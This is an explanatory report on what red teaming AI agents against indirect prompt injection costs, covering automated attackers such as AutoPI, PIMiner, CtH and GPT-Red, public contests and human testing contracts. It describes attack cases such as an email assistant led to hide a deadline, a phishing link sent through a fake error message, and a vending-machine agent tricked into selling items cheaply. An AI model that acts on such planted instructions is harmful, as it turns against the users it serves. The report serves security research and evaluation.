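# The cost of automated and human red teaming for deployed AI agents

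## Red teaming an AI agent and measuring what it costs

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a hostile outsider does. AI agents are among its newer targets. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as an email account, a web browser or a terminal. The agent in the Atlas browser, for example, views web pages and clicks and types in the user's own browser, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Such an agent spends much of its time reading text that strangers wrote, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text. Developers pay people and run programs to find the instructions that work. These searches vary widely in cost and results, and the published figures are hard to compare because they measure different things.

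### How a planted instruction reaches an agent

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to check the inbox for anything urgent. One message looks like ordinary marketing, but its sender has added instructions telling the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this case, which comes from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI.

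This is called indirect prompt injection. Instructions hidden in content an agent reads make it act for the attacker instead of the user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that the underlying weakness is an old one in computer security. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the email all reach the model as one input, with no hard boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read.

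A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection, although the two often appear together in the literature. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish them by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model developer's rules, usually to obtain harmful content. In a prompt injection, an outsider tries to turn the system against its user, for example by making it leak a file, delete a folder or send an email the user never meant to send. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, define a direct form of prompt injection as text that a user types into the chat to override the developer's instructions. From here on, "prompt injection" without an adjective means the indirect form.

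To test an agent, a red team sets up scenarios, each consisting of a user's task, an attacker's goal and a place where the attacker can insert text. An attempt is one run of the agent on one candidate text. Every number that follows depends on the chosen definition of success. In most of the Gray Swan scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply hid this from the user.

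Tests also tend to favour the attacker. Contestants could read the whole conversation up to the point of insertion and knew the exact action they had to trigger, while a criminal would usually have to guess at both. The measured costs are therefore probably lower than those of attacking a stranger's deployed agent.

### Where the attacks come from

Developers draw on four sources of attacks. One is an automated attacker, a program, usually built on a language model, that writes, tests and revises attacks without a person. The one OpenAI built for Atlas writes a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the target agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises and retests the injection several times before it produces a final version.

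Hired testers do much the same by hand, using their own ideas about what might work. In one exercise, staff at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from late 2024. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and their strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used while writing it.

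Red-teaming contests are open to anyone and pay prizes. The Gray Swan contest drew 464 participants over three weeks with a prize pool of $40,000. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues for this format because contestants keep adapting to the particular model they are attacking, as real adversaries do, whereas a fixed list of known attacks becomes outdated.

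The last source is the bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw. The developer pays nothing for failed attempts, but someone has to read every report, including the invalid ones.

A developer can use all of these sources at once. OpenAI had a human red-teaming campaign and reports from outsiders alongside its automated attacker, and observed the automated attacker using strategies that had appeared in neither. To divide a budget among the sources, a developer would want to know each one's price, its yield (how many working attacks or broken scenarios a given effort produces) and its novelty (how many of those attacks differ from what the developer already had).

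The price per success can be badly misleading on its own. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 39 hacking challenges, which are not prompt injections but raise the same accounting problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest price per solved challenge, $0.42, but it refused about nine in ten of the runs and solved the equivalent of fewer than four challenges. GPT-5.5 cost $1.16 per solved challenge and solved 94% of the challenges.

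### Building the cost curve

The total cost of a search has three parts:

total cost = set-up cost + (number of attempts × cost per attempt) + cost of checking the results

Set-up covers what the red team spends before its first attempt, for example on building scenarios or training an attacker model. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate that training one attacker, Climbing the Hill (CtH), would take at least 78 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on their hardware. Their own attacker, AutoPI, needs no training.

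Each attempt requires writing an attack and running the target agent, and for an automated attacker the writing can take most of the compute. AutoPI adds one short model call to each run of the target and uses about 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt in total. PIMiner, an attacker that reasons over a long library of strategies, uses about 14 GPU-seconds because it writes roughly ten thousand tokens (word fragments) each time. For a human tester, the main cost is hours of work.

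Checking is the part that published figures most often leave out. The dollar figures from Kassianik and colleagues, for example, explicitly exclude analysts' review time, along with servers and storage. It can be a large omission when successes are rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relevant formula. If a fraction α of attempts truly succeed, and an automated judge flags a share TPR of the real successes and a share FPR of the failures, then the measured success rate will on average be

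TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an illustrative run of 10,000 attempts, 50 truly succeed (α = 0.005), and the judge flags 90% of the successes and 1% of the failures. It therefore flags 45 real successes and about 100 failures, so more than two thirds of the flagged cases are false positives despite the low error rate on failures. If a person reviews every flagged case at $20 each, the review costs about $2,900, or $64 for each real attack, on top of the cost of the attempts.

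Plotting total or marginal spending against the number of working, or of distinct, attacks found gives the cost curve. Its slope depends mostly on how often attempts succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attack works. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, so

expected cost of a success = c/p.

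At two cents per attempt and a 1% chance of success, a working attack costs $2 on average. Halving the price per attempt reduces that cost as much as doubling the success rate. The success rate, p, depends on both the attack and the target. The CAISI exercise raised p from 0.11 to 0.81 without changing the model.

An average says little about how long a particular search will take. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k if the attempts are independent, so

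chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a probability of success of p = 0.01, the first success takes 100 attempts on average, but 100 attempts produce at least one success only 63% of the time. A red team needs about 300 attempts to be 95% sure of a success. The corresponding measure over a set of scenarios is ASR@k, the share of scenarios broken at least once within k attempts.

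The independence assumption fits a program that draws fresh attacks at random, or repeats the same one against a model whose output varies, but not an attacker that learns. Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with attempts that build on earlier results, using the same attacker model and the same number of queries to the target. The attacker broke more test cases when it could see each result before writing the next attack, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. A formula that takes p from the first attempt will therefore tend to overstate the cost of later success for attackers that learn.

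### Why averages mislead

The formula for repeated attempts holds for a single scenario with a single p. Using p averaged over many scenarios gives wrong answers, sometimes very wrong ones.

Suppose half the scenarios have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0 because no attack will ever work there. The average p is 0.05, so for 50 attempts the formula predicts that 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, of scenarios will break. The true figure is about 50%, because nearly all of the vulnerable scenarios break and none of the others do. Another thousand attempts would barely raise it.

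The error also affects cost estimates. With p = 0.05, one would expect to pay for 20 attempts per broken scenario. If the red team attacks 100 such scenarios, stopping at the first success or after 50 attempts, the 50 vulnerable scenarios take about 500 attempts in total and the 50 invulnerable ones take 2,500. The red team therefore pays for about 60 attempts per broken scenario, three times the estimate. Most of the money goes on scenarios that cannot be broken, which the red team could not have identified in advance.

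Real measurements show the same pattern. CAISI tried five attack goals against the same agent, and the average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every goal had had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of a given goal failing all 25 times would have been less than one in a billion. The goals instead varied in difficulty, from some that were easy from the start to some that stayed hard even after repeated attempts.

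Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported from the model's system card, look similar. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 99% within 25 attempts. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. This is reassuring but doesn't prove immunity, because 200 independent failures on a single scenario are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt.

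Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why this happens in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They reanalysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests against several leading models. Each individual request followed the formula, with the chance that every attempt fails shrinking exponentially. The average success rate over all requests usually rose far more slowly, following a power law in which each doubling of the attempts reduces the negative logarithm of that rate by a fixed proportion. The cause is a small group of requests with a tiny but non-zero chance of success per attempt (p). The number of these requests in a test set determines the shape of the curve when the number of attempts (k) is high, and it is almost impossible to infer that shape from the average p.

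The average success rate can also stay the same while the result of repeated attacks changes. Chouldechova and colleagues raised the randomness of a model's output and found that the average success rate on one attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts still rose, because more requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

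### When automation pays for itself

Automation usually swaps a high cost per finding for a high cost at the start. Let F be the cost of setting up an automated attacker, a its cost per finding after that, and h the cost per finding from human testers. Then n findings cost h × n from people and F + a × n from the machine, and the two totals are equal at

n* = F/(h − a).

If F = $10,000, h = $500 and a = $2, numbers chosen only for illustration, the break-even point n* is 10,000/498, or about 20 findings. A developer who needs five attacks should hire someone, while one who needs several hundred to train a model on should probably build an automated system.

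The crossover depends little on the price of automated attempts. If the target becomes ten times harder to break, so that a rises from $2 to $20, the crossover moves only from 20 findings to 21. Review costs matter more. If each automated finding needs $200 more review than a human one, the crossover rises to about 34 findings, and once a reaches h, automated red teaming never becomes cheaper than human red teaming.

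The formula also treats findings as interchangeable and in endless supply, and I would expect that to be the weaker assumption in practice.

 An automated attacker that runs dry after 15 distinct attacks never reaches a crossover at 20, however little each one cost.

### Four prices for the same search

A published "cost per attack" may mean the cost per attempt, per successful attempt, per broken scenario or per new technique. Changing the unit can reverse a ranking of red-teaming methods by cost.

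The Gray Swan results show how much the choice of denominator matters, even before costs are expressed in money. Contestants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 for judging and had 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust. That is about 200 attempts per success against Opus and 12 against Gemini, a seventeenfold difference. By scenario, they succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 and against Gemini in all 37, less than a threefold difference. Both counts are correct; they differ because contestants could keep attacking a scenario after it had been broken, so the successes against Gemini include many repeats.

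The same confusion affects comparisons between attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a jailbreak study that reported 89% success for its new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each request, while the older one had a single final try. With 392 tries, even a method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

Damianakis and Psounis avoid this by giving each attacker roughly the same computing budget, about 51 GPU-hours, to attack an agent running on the open model Qwen3.6-35B in some 950 scenarios. They count only the first success in each scenario, so a success and a broken scenario are the same thing here. Dividing the budget by their results gives three different prices for AutoPI, in the version that sweeps through a fixed list of 34 techniques, and for CtH:

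| Cost of | AutoPI | CtH, with a share of its training |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.6 GPU-seconds | at least 4.7 GPU-seconds |
| One broken scenario | about 450 GPU-seconds | at least 230 GPU-seconds |
| One technique that worked at least once | about 1.6 GPU-hours | at least 2.4 GPU-hours |

AutoPI uses much less compute per attempt, but CtH breaks about twice as many scenarios for the same computing budget. AutoPI has higher technique coverage, which is the share of the listed techniques for which at least one attack worked. The CtH figures also depend on how many attempts its owner runs, because the compute used for training is spread across them. An attempt takes 1.8 GPU-seconds excluding training, and the total per attempt approaches that figure as the number of attempts grows.

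The most relevant cost measure depends on why someone is attacking the agent. A developer collecting attacks as training data gains little from more variations on a known technique and should look at the cost per new technique. Someone deciding whether an agent is safe to release will care more about the cost per broken scenario. A criminal may need only one success, provided it brings in more than the failed attempts cost.

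## What automated attacks cost

Automated attackers differ most in how much their owners spend before the first attempt. The cheapest need only a written list of known techniques and an ordinary language model. The most expensive one with published details used about as much computing power as a major stage in training a commercial model. Spending more up front can raise the success rate or make later attempts cheaper, but the owner must use the attacker enough to justify the expense.

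### Sweeping through known techniques

AutoPI, the attacker built by Damianakis and Psounis, starts from PIAtlas, a catalogue that sorts prompt injections by how they are written, for instance whether they imitate a system message, disguise their wording or claim authority. The catalogue has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, AutoPI takes the catalogue, the user's task and the attacker's goal as input, then works in up to three phases.

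AutoPI can begin with a seed, a fixed injection written earlier. In the next phase, the sweep, a language model reads the definition of one sub-technique and writes one short line that applies it to the scenario. AutoPI inserts the line, runs the target agent once and checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. In the last phase, it returns to the lines that failed. A judge model reads a shortened record of each failed run and picks a reason from a fixed list, such as that the agent treated the text as mere data. The writing model uses this diagnosis to write a different line based on the same sub-technique.

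In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, while the attacker wants the agent to send the colleague a phishing link. AutoPI succeeded on its seventh attempt, using a line on the article's web page that looked like an error message.

The catalogue has 132 lines, so the search makes up to 529 attempts per scenario, one with the seed and four for each line (the line itself and three rewrites). By default, it stops at the first success. Damianakis and Psounis also tested a version that does not use the catalogue and makes up to 600 attempts with rewrites of the seed.

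### Letting a model plan the search

AutoDojo, like AutoPI, works without training, but it gives the attacking model more freedom. According to Damianakis and Psounis, a general-purpose model proposes an injection, observes the result and revises it, drawing on an open-ended set of strategies. The resulting injections are reusable. In the researchers' tests, the model reasoned at length before writing, and each attempt generated about 2,300 tokens, compared with 500 for AutoPI, which made it almost five times as expensive.

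Both programs need someone to give them the scenario and the goal. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that looks for its own scenarios and goals. The attacker is given a description of the agent, its tools and the places where outside content can reach it. Before running any test, it maps possible routes from that content to a harmful action, for example from a calendar entry through the agent's planning to an outgoing email.

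Two prompted models then use the map to propose tests. One looks for new kinds of harm, and the other follows up on tests that worked or nearly worked. Each proposal specifies a consequence, a method and a place to insert the injection. Another model writes the injection and an innocent user request that will lead the agent to read it. After each test, ASPIRE records on the map how far the attack got. A run has eight rounds of up to 16 tests each, for a maximum of 128, and ends with a report on how each successful injection reached its target.

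The attack depends heavily on planning. When He and colleagues removed the map, the attack's success rate on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of simulated office tasks, fell from 52.4% of tests to zero. When they kept the map but replaced the two specialised models with a single generic one, the rate was 34.7%.

ASPIRE's cost per confirmed vulnerability ranged from $0.23 to $0.69 on AgentDojo and from $0.68 to $2.00 on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and more complicated tasks. The lowest cost, $0.23, came from an attacker running on GPT-5.6 Luna, even though only 25.9% of its tests succeeded. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, 52.4% of tests succeeded and each vulnerability took fewer tokens, but it cost $0.51 because the tokens were more expensive.

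The higher token use per vulnerability on AgentDyn seems to come from longer tests. If each successful test counts as one vulnerability, multiplying the tokens per vulnerability by the success rate gives the tokens per test, which range from 50,000 to 73,000 on AgentDojo and from 141,000 to 218,000 on AgentDyn. Two of the four attacker models used more tokens per vulnerability on AgentDyn even though they succeeded more often there.

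These prices probably don't cover the full cost of running the target. Dividing the price by the token count gives each attacker model almost exactly the same rate on both benchmarks, about $3.80 per million tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash and $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna. But the main target agent ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash regardless of the attacker, so it seems the calculation either omits the target's tokens or prices them at the attacker's rate.

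ASPIRE's price is for finding some weakness in an agent, because ASPIRE chooses the harm, the place and the user's request. Three other attackers, two of which had to work with fixed user tasks, succeeded in under 1% of tests against the same Gemini agents. Getting one particular attack to work in one particular situation could cost far more than $2.

### Keeping what earlier searches learned

An attacker that starts from scratch on each scenario has to rediscover the same tricks. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built PIMiner to save those tricks in a library of written strategies. They trained it on 20 scenarios from each of two benchmarks against each of four models, ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a total of 160 cases.

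For each case, a router model picks up to three relevant strategies from the library. An attacker model reads them along with notes from earlier cases, then makes up to ten attempts, analyzing each failure before trying again. After each batch of 20 cases, a third model, the digester, updates the library. It adds new strategies, changes the advice on when to use the old ones, and records how they failed, so even a batch with no successes can improve the library.

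Most of the money goes on the attacker model. Wang and colleagues estimate a total cost of about $147 at normal API prices: about $115 for the attacker, $7 for the router, $5 for the digester and $20 for the target models. They put their own extra spending at only about $20, because the attacker, router and digester ran on a subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The attacker is expensive mainly because of the amount of input it processes. During training it used about 78 million input tokens and generated 1.6 million output tokens, because the strategies and the case history have to be included in the input for every attempt. About 80% of the input was repeated text that the provider had cached, which is usually billed at a discount. The router limits the amount of input. In tests with two cheaper attacker models, it cut their input by 43% and 61%, with little or no loss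 of success.

The $147 library contains seven strategies, at about $21 each. They are plain text, so other attackers can use them too. When Wang and colleagues gave the library to an older search method running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method's success rate against GPT-4o mini rose from 14% to 52% of scenarios. The cost of mining the library can therefore be spread over many users as well as many targets, and someone who obtains a copy pays none of it.

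### Training an attacker with rewards

Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model on its own attempts. The model writes injections, receives a reward when one works, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. This works badly against a very robust target because the attacker rarely earns a reward to learn from. Climbing the Hill (CtH) addresses this problem with a curriculum that starts with a weak target and moves on to stronger ones.

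Damianakis and Psounis report that the released version of CtH is a small model with 4 billion parameters, and that its developers trained it against GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra in turn. The training took about 90,000 calls to the targets. The developers did not publish the training cost, so Damianakis and Psounis repeated one of the three stages on their own machines, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. That stage took 13 hours on two GPUs, or 26 GPU-hours, which they multiplied by three to estimate 78 GPU-hours for all three stages.

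The real training probably cost more because its targets were paid commercial models. Wang and colleagues say 10,000 queries to a model like GPT-5 can cost over $100. At that rate, 90,000 queries would cost more than $900, although GPT-5 nano is much cheaper than GPT-5. CtH's developers could not afford a further stage against a more robust model.

### Four attackers on an equal budget

In their equal-budget comparison, Damianakis and Psounis ran four of these attackers against the Qwen agent. The 949 scenarios come from AgentDojo and involve simulated bank accounts, Slack channels, travel bookings and a workspace with email, calendar and files. A program checked whether each attack had achieved its goal.

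The full AutoPI sweep generated 147 million tokens across the benchmark, which takes 51 GPU-hours at a typical server speed of 800 tokens per GPU-second. This set the budget that each of the other attacks was meant to have, including training, but AutoDojo used about three times that much to reach its 62.2%.

| Attacker | Set-up | GPU-seconds per attempt, with training | Most attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, all four areas | Scenarios broken, without workspace |
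|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | none | 0.6 | 529 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | none | 0.6 | 601 | 68.2% | 86.9% |
| AutoDojo | none | 2.9 | 99 per insertion point, plus 5 replays | not run | 62.2% |
| PIMiner | about 2 GPU-hours | 14.5 | 32 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| CtH | at least 78 GPU-hours | at least 4.7 | 41 | 84.1% | 96.9% |

AutoDojo does not support the workspace scenarios, which are the hardest and make up 560 of the 949.

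CtH has the highest success rate by a wide margin, and much of its lead appears on the first attempt, when it broke 42.6% of scenarios, compared with 31.9% for PIMiner and 10.4% for AutoPI's seed. PIMiner had an advantage because Damianakis and Psounis had mined its library on AgentDojo scenarios against the same Qwen model.

The equal budget favors CtH in one respect, because it includes only part of the training time. Training CtH took 78 GPU-hours, more than the 51 available. Damianakis and Psounis spread those 78 hours over all 99,000 attempts that CtH made in their experiments on two benchmarks, and counted only the share for the attempts in this test. Someone who trained CtH just for this test would have used up the budget before making an attempt.

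Whether CtH's training is worthwhile depends on which attack it is compared with. The seed-rewriting version of AutoPI used three quarters of the budget and needed about 210 GPU-seconds per broken scenario, less than half as much as the full sweep. Once trained, CtH needed about 90. Dividing the GPU time spent on training by the difference, as in the break-even formula for people and machines, gives a break-even point of roughly 2,300 broken scenarios. AgentDojo contains fewer scenarios than that, but a developer who tests every new model would reach that number quickly. The calculation somewhat undervalues CtH, because CtH also broke many scenarios that AutoPI could not.

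AutoPI's good result with the seed depends on text that AgentDojo's creators wrote for their own benchmark. When Damianakis and Psounis tried the same seed on IPI Arena, a set of 41 scenarios from the Gray Swan contest, it broke none of them. Rewriting the seed eventually broke 11, while the full sweep broke 14, CtH 15 and PIMiner 16. With so few scenarios, the top three are practically tied.

AutoPI does not always use several times less compute per attempt than CtH. On IPI Arena, an AutoPI attempt took 1.8 GPU-seconds, slightly more than the 1.6 for CtH without training.

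The counting method probably makes PIMiner look cheaper than it is. It converts the tokens that models write into GPU time but ignores the tokens they read, and PIMiner's attacker read almost 50 tokens for each one it wrote in the training run that Wang and colleagues priced. All these figures also come from attacks on a fairly vulnerable target. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more resistant model, none of the four attackers broke more than 7% of the scenarios it tried.

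### Self-play at OpenAI

GPT-Red takes reinforcement learning much further. Wallace and colleagues trained it at OpenAI against defender models that were learning at the same time, a method known as self-play. The attacker has a terminal for writing files and programs, and a tool that tests a draft attack on the defender. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender to carry it out.
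2. It chooses a place where the attacker may write, usually the response from a tool, and a goal such as leaking a key or deleting files.
3. The attacker drafts an injection, tests it on the defender, studies the result and revises it until it is ready to submit a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject an attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach. The attacker then gets no reward.
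5. The system inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue with its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

As defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. Wallace and colleagues first trained an attacker this way against a single defender, but it often settled on a narrow set of attacks. They got more varied attacks by training it against many defenders with different weaknesses.

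Much of the computing must go to the defender and the attacker. Each attack may require several complete runs of the defender before the final one, and the attacker began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. The attack scenarios also had to cover browsing, email, calendars, coding and screenshots. OpenAI adapted them from tasks it already had for training its ordinary models, an advantage few outside researchers would have.

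OpenAI has disclosed the scale of GPT-Red's training but not its price. Wallace and colleagues say the training took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning used to post-train recent GPT-5 production models. Post-training is the stage that turns a model that has learned to predict text into a usable assistant. They call it the largest published use of reinforcement learning for safety. The comparison doesn't include the weaker predecessors that OpenAI trained over six months, starting with the attackers it used for GPT-5.2.

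Such an investment makes sense only when spread over a very large number of attacks. If the training cost a hypothetical $10 million, it would add $10,000 to the cost of each attack over 1,000 attacks, but only $1 over ten million. OpenAI wanted a steady supply of attacks for training GPT-5.6 and later models, so its added cost per attack could plausibly be near the low end of that range.

The attacker also has to work on systems it did not train against, or its owner would have to pay to retrain it for every new target. GPT-Red worked on such systems in several tests, and in one it found more working attacks than human testers had. In another, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel someone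 else's order.

### The published dollar figures

Some of the most detailed dollar figures come from research on jailbreaks. They help break down the spending, but a jailbreak attempt is usually a short exchange with a chat model, while an attempt against an agent can involve many steps and tool calls.

In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had a coding agent improve an entire attack program. In each cycle, the agent edits the program, which then produces jailbreaks for five minutes. Three judge models from different companies score the results. The system keeps the edit if the score rises and otherwise restores the earlier version.

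The two discovery runs cost $115.85 in total and took about 15 hours. The first, against four moderately robust models, cost $41.07 and found 579 jailbreaks, or about 7 cents each. The second, against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, cost $74.78 and found 258, or 29 cents each. Judging accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending, because all three judges read every prompt and response. Writing the prompts cost almost nothing.

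Prompts that succeeded once in these runs often failed when reused. When Gautam and colleagues sent the prompts from the second run again, only about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. The cost per jailbreak is therefore 29 cents if every initial success counts, but roughly 70 cents to $1 if only those that work again count.

| System | Target | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
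| ASPIRE on AgentDojo | agents | one confirmed vulnerability | $0.23 to $0.69 |
| ASPIRE on AgentDyn | agents | one confirmed vulnerability | $0.68 to $2.00 |
| PIMiner, with a subscription | agents | one strategy library | about $20, plus the subscription |
| PIMiner, without a subscription | agents | one strategy library | about $147 |
| AutoRISE | jailbreaks of chat models | two discovery runs, 837 jailbreaks | $115.85 |

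PIMiner's price is only a set-up cost, and its owner still has to pay for every attack that uses the library.

*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also targets jailbreaks but redesigns more than AutoRISE does. In each generation, GPT-5 writes several complete attack systems, and the program tests them on a small set of harmful requests and keeps the best. After six generations, it had a system that succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. The paper's main text gives no dollar cost for the search. API fees alone would have understated it because the target models ran on the researchers' own computers.

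### Costs outside these figures

The largest cost these figures leave out is people's time. At an illustrative $100 an hour, two days of a researcher's work cost $1,600, about six times the PIMiner and AutoRISE bills combined. People also designed each attacker and supplied much of the knowledge that makes these programs effective. AutoPI needs a catalogue of techniques, and its best result on AgentDojo needed a good seed.

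Yuan and colleagues tested how much such groundwork matters by removing the stronger of AgenticRed's two starting examples, an attack system they had adapted from earlier research. Without it, the search stopped improving after the second generation. A low price for an automated search can thus depend on expensive earlier work that the price doesn't include.

Building test environments is another cost, which ASPIRE, PIMiner and AutoPI mostly avoided by using public benchmarks with working tools and simulated accounts. A company testing its own product would need a safe copy of it, with realistic data and a reliable way to detect harm. AutoPI needs only a small adapter to connect to a new benchmark, but someone has to build the benchmark first.

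Even the computing bill can be larger than the published figure. The full AutoPI sweep counts as 51 GPU-hours of work, but Damianakis and Psounis had GPUs assigned to it for about 96 GPU-hours, partly because many sat idle near the end of the run. Anyone renting the GPUs would pay for all 96. Published totals also tend to cover only the final, successful version of a system, not the failed experiments that led to it.

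Mistakes by automated judges add a less visible cost. When Gautam and colleagues compared their three-judge panel with human labels, they found that on average only 66.5% of the responses it flagged using a widely used scoring guide were harmful. Their own guide raised this to 91.3%, but on the two larger test sets the panel still flagged about 3.6% of harmless responses.

That error rate matters most when real successes are rare, as in the earlier example of 10,000 attempts. AutoRISE's original techniques had a measured success rate of 1% to 2% against the two strongest targets. The error rate may be lower there, though, because plain refusals are probably easier to judge than the responses in the test sets.

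Subscriptions can also make an attack look cheaper than it is. PIMiner's $20 is only 14% of the $147 that the same work would cost at normal API prices. A flat-fee plan covered the rest, and the provider can limit how much work a customer gets for that fee. The $147 figure is the safer guide for anyone planning to mine strategies at scale.

Some models also refuse to help with attacks. AutoPI's writing model, an open model the researchers ran themselves, returned no usable text for 24% of the full sweep's attempts on IPI Arena because it refused some of the goals. When Damianakis and Psounis later used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify the successful injections, Anthropic's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the calls. A red team that relies on commercial models has to budget for such refusals or arrange special access.

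## What hired testers and public contests cost

People work far more slowly than automated attackers, so the price of human red teaming depends mainly on who pays for their time. Hired testers charge by the day whether or not their attacks succeed. Contest organisers offer a fixed sum, and most contestants earn little or nothing.

### What a buyer pays for

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tests its models with outside experts. Before testing begins, OpenAI's staff decide which risks to examine, then recruit people who know those subjects. For GPT-4 they wanted expertise in cybersecurity and the natural sciences, among other fields, while for the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and bias mattered more.

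Staff also choose which version of the model the testers will see. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by the time the product is ready. The testers need an interface, instructions and a format for recording what they find, usually the full conversation, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. Afterwards, someone at OpenAI has to decide whether each example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one.

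The findings describe the system as it was when tested, so buyers who often change their product have to pay for retesting. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), testers may try several versions during one campaign. OpenAI also turns their work into automated tests that it can repeat cheaply. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' and used a GPT-4 classifier to check how the system handled them.

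Ahmad and colleagues say this form of red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that organisations with fewer resources may not be able to do it at scale. They also predicted that testers would need more knowledge and effort as models improved. Testers who regularly work with harmful material need fair pay and mental health support. Outsiders with early access may gain an advantage in their own research or business, and newly discovered attacks can leak. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar reason for building GPT-Red, describing existing approaches to red teaming as a bottleneck because they do not scale.

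### Day rates and contract values

Suppliers to the British public sector have to publish their prices. In January 2026, one supplier charged £1,200 for an eight-hour day of ordinary penetration testing, £1,600 for AI penetration testing and £1,800 for general red teaming, according to Digital Marketplace's *G-Cloud 14 Rate Card Template* (2026). In May 2024, the same supplier charged £1,600 for red teaming and did not list AI testing, according to Digital Marketplace's *G-Cloud 14 Rate Card Template* (2024). Bulletproof's *Red Teaming G-Cloud Price List* (2024) gives £1,400 a day, with discounts for larger jobs.

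The testers probably receive well under half of this. IT Jobs Watch's *Red Team Contracts* (2025) puts the median rate for a British red team contractor at £600 a day. That figure comes from only 19 advertised rates, and the jobs were in general security, so the comparison is rough. The supplier's margin has to cover recruitment, management, days without a client and profit.

Whole contracts give a better idea of what an AI red team costs. The British government paid £160,750 for about three and a half months of work in early 2024, according to Contracts Finder's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024). At £1,600 a day, that would buy about 100 days of one person's work, or between one and two people working full time for that period.

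Contracts Finder (2024) also lists a nine-month contract worth £459,875 between the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Pattern Labs. At the same day rate, this would again pay for about one and a half full-time people. Pattern Labs had to provide a research team that met one of the institute's researchers every week. The news site PublicTechnology, quoting what appears to be the same contract, reported that the first month was for scoping and a written plan, followed by five months of reports, code and data, with an option for three more months.

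The institute paid for some of the preparation under a separate contract, which gave the AI company Faculty £298,630 to map the ways into selected commercial AI systems and the safeguards protecting them (Contracts Finder, 2024). A contract's price may also rise after it is signed. The government extended a contract for cyber evaluation and safeguards work, increasing its value by half, from £195,434 to £293,151, in under three months (Contracts Finder, 2024).

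For comparison, the institute's contract for conventional security tests of up to 20 applications a year was worth £150,000, according to Find a Tender, the government's site for larger contracts. If the contract covered one year and the institute had all 20 applications tested, each test cost £7,500, less than five days of AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day.

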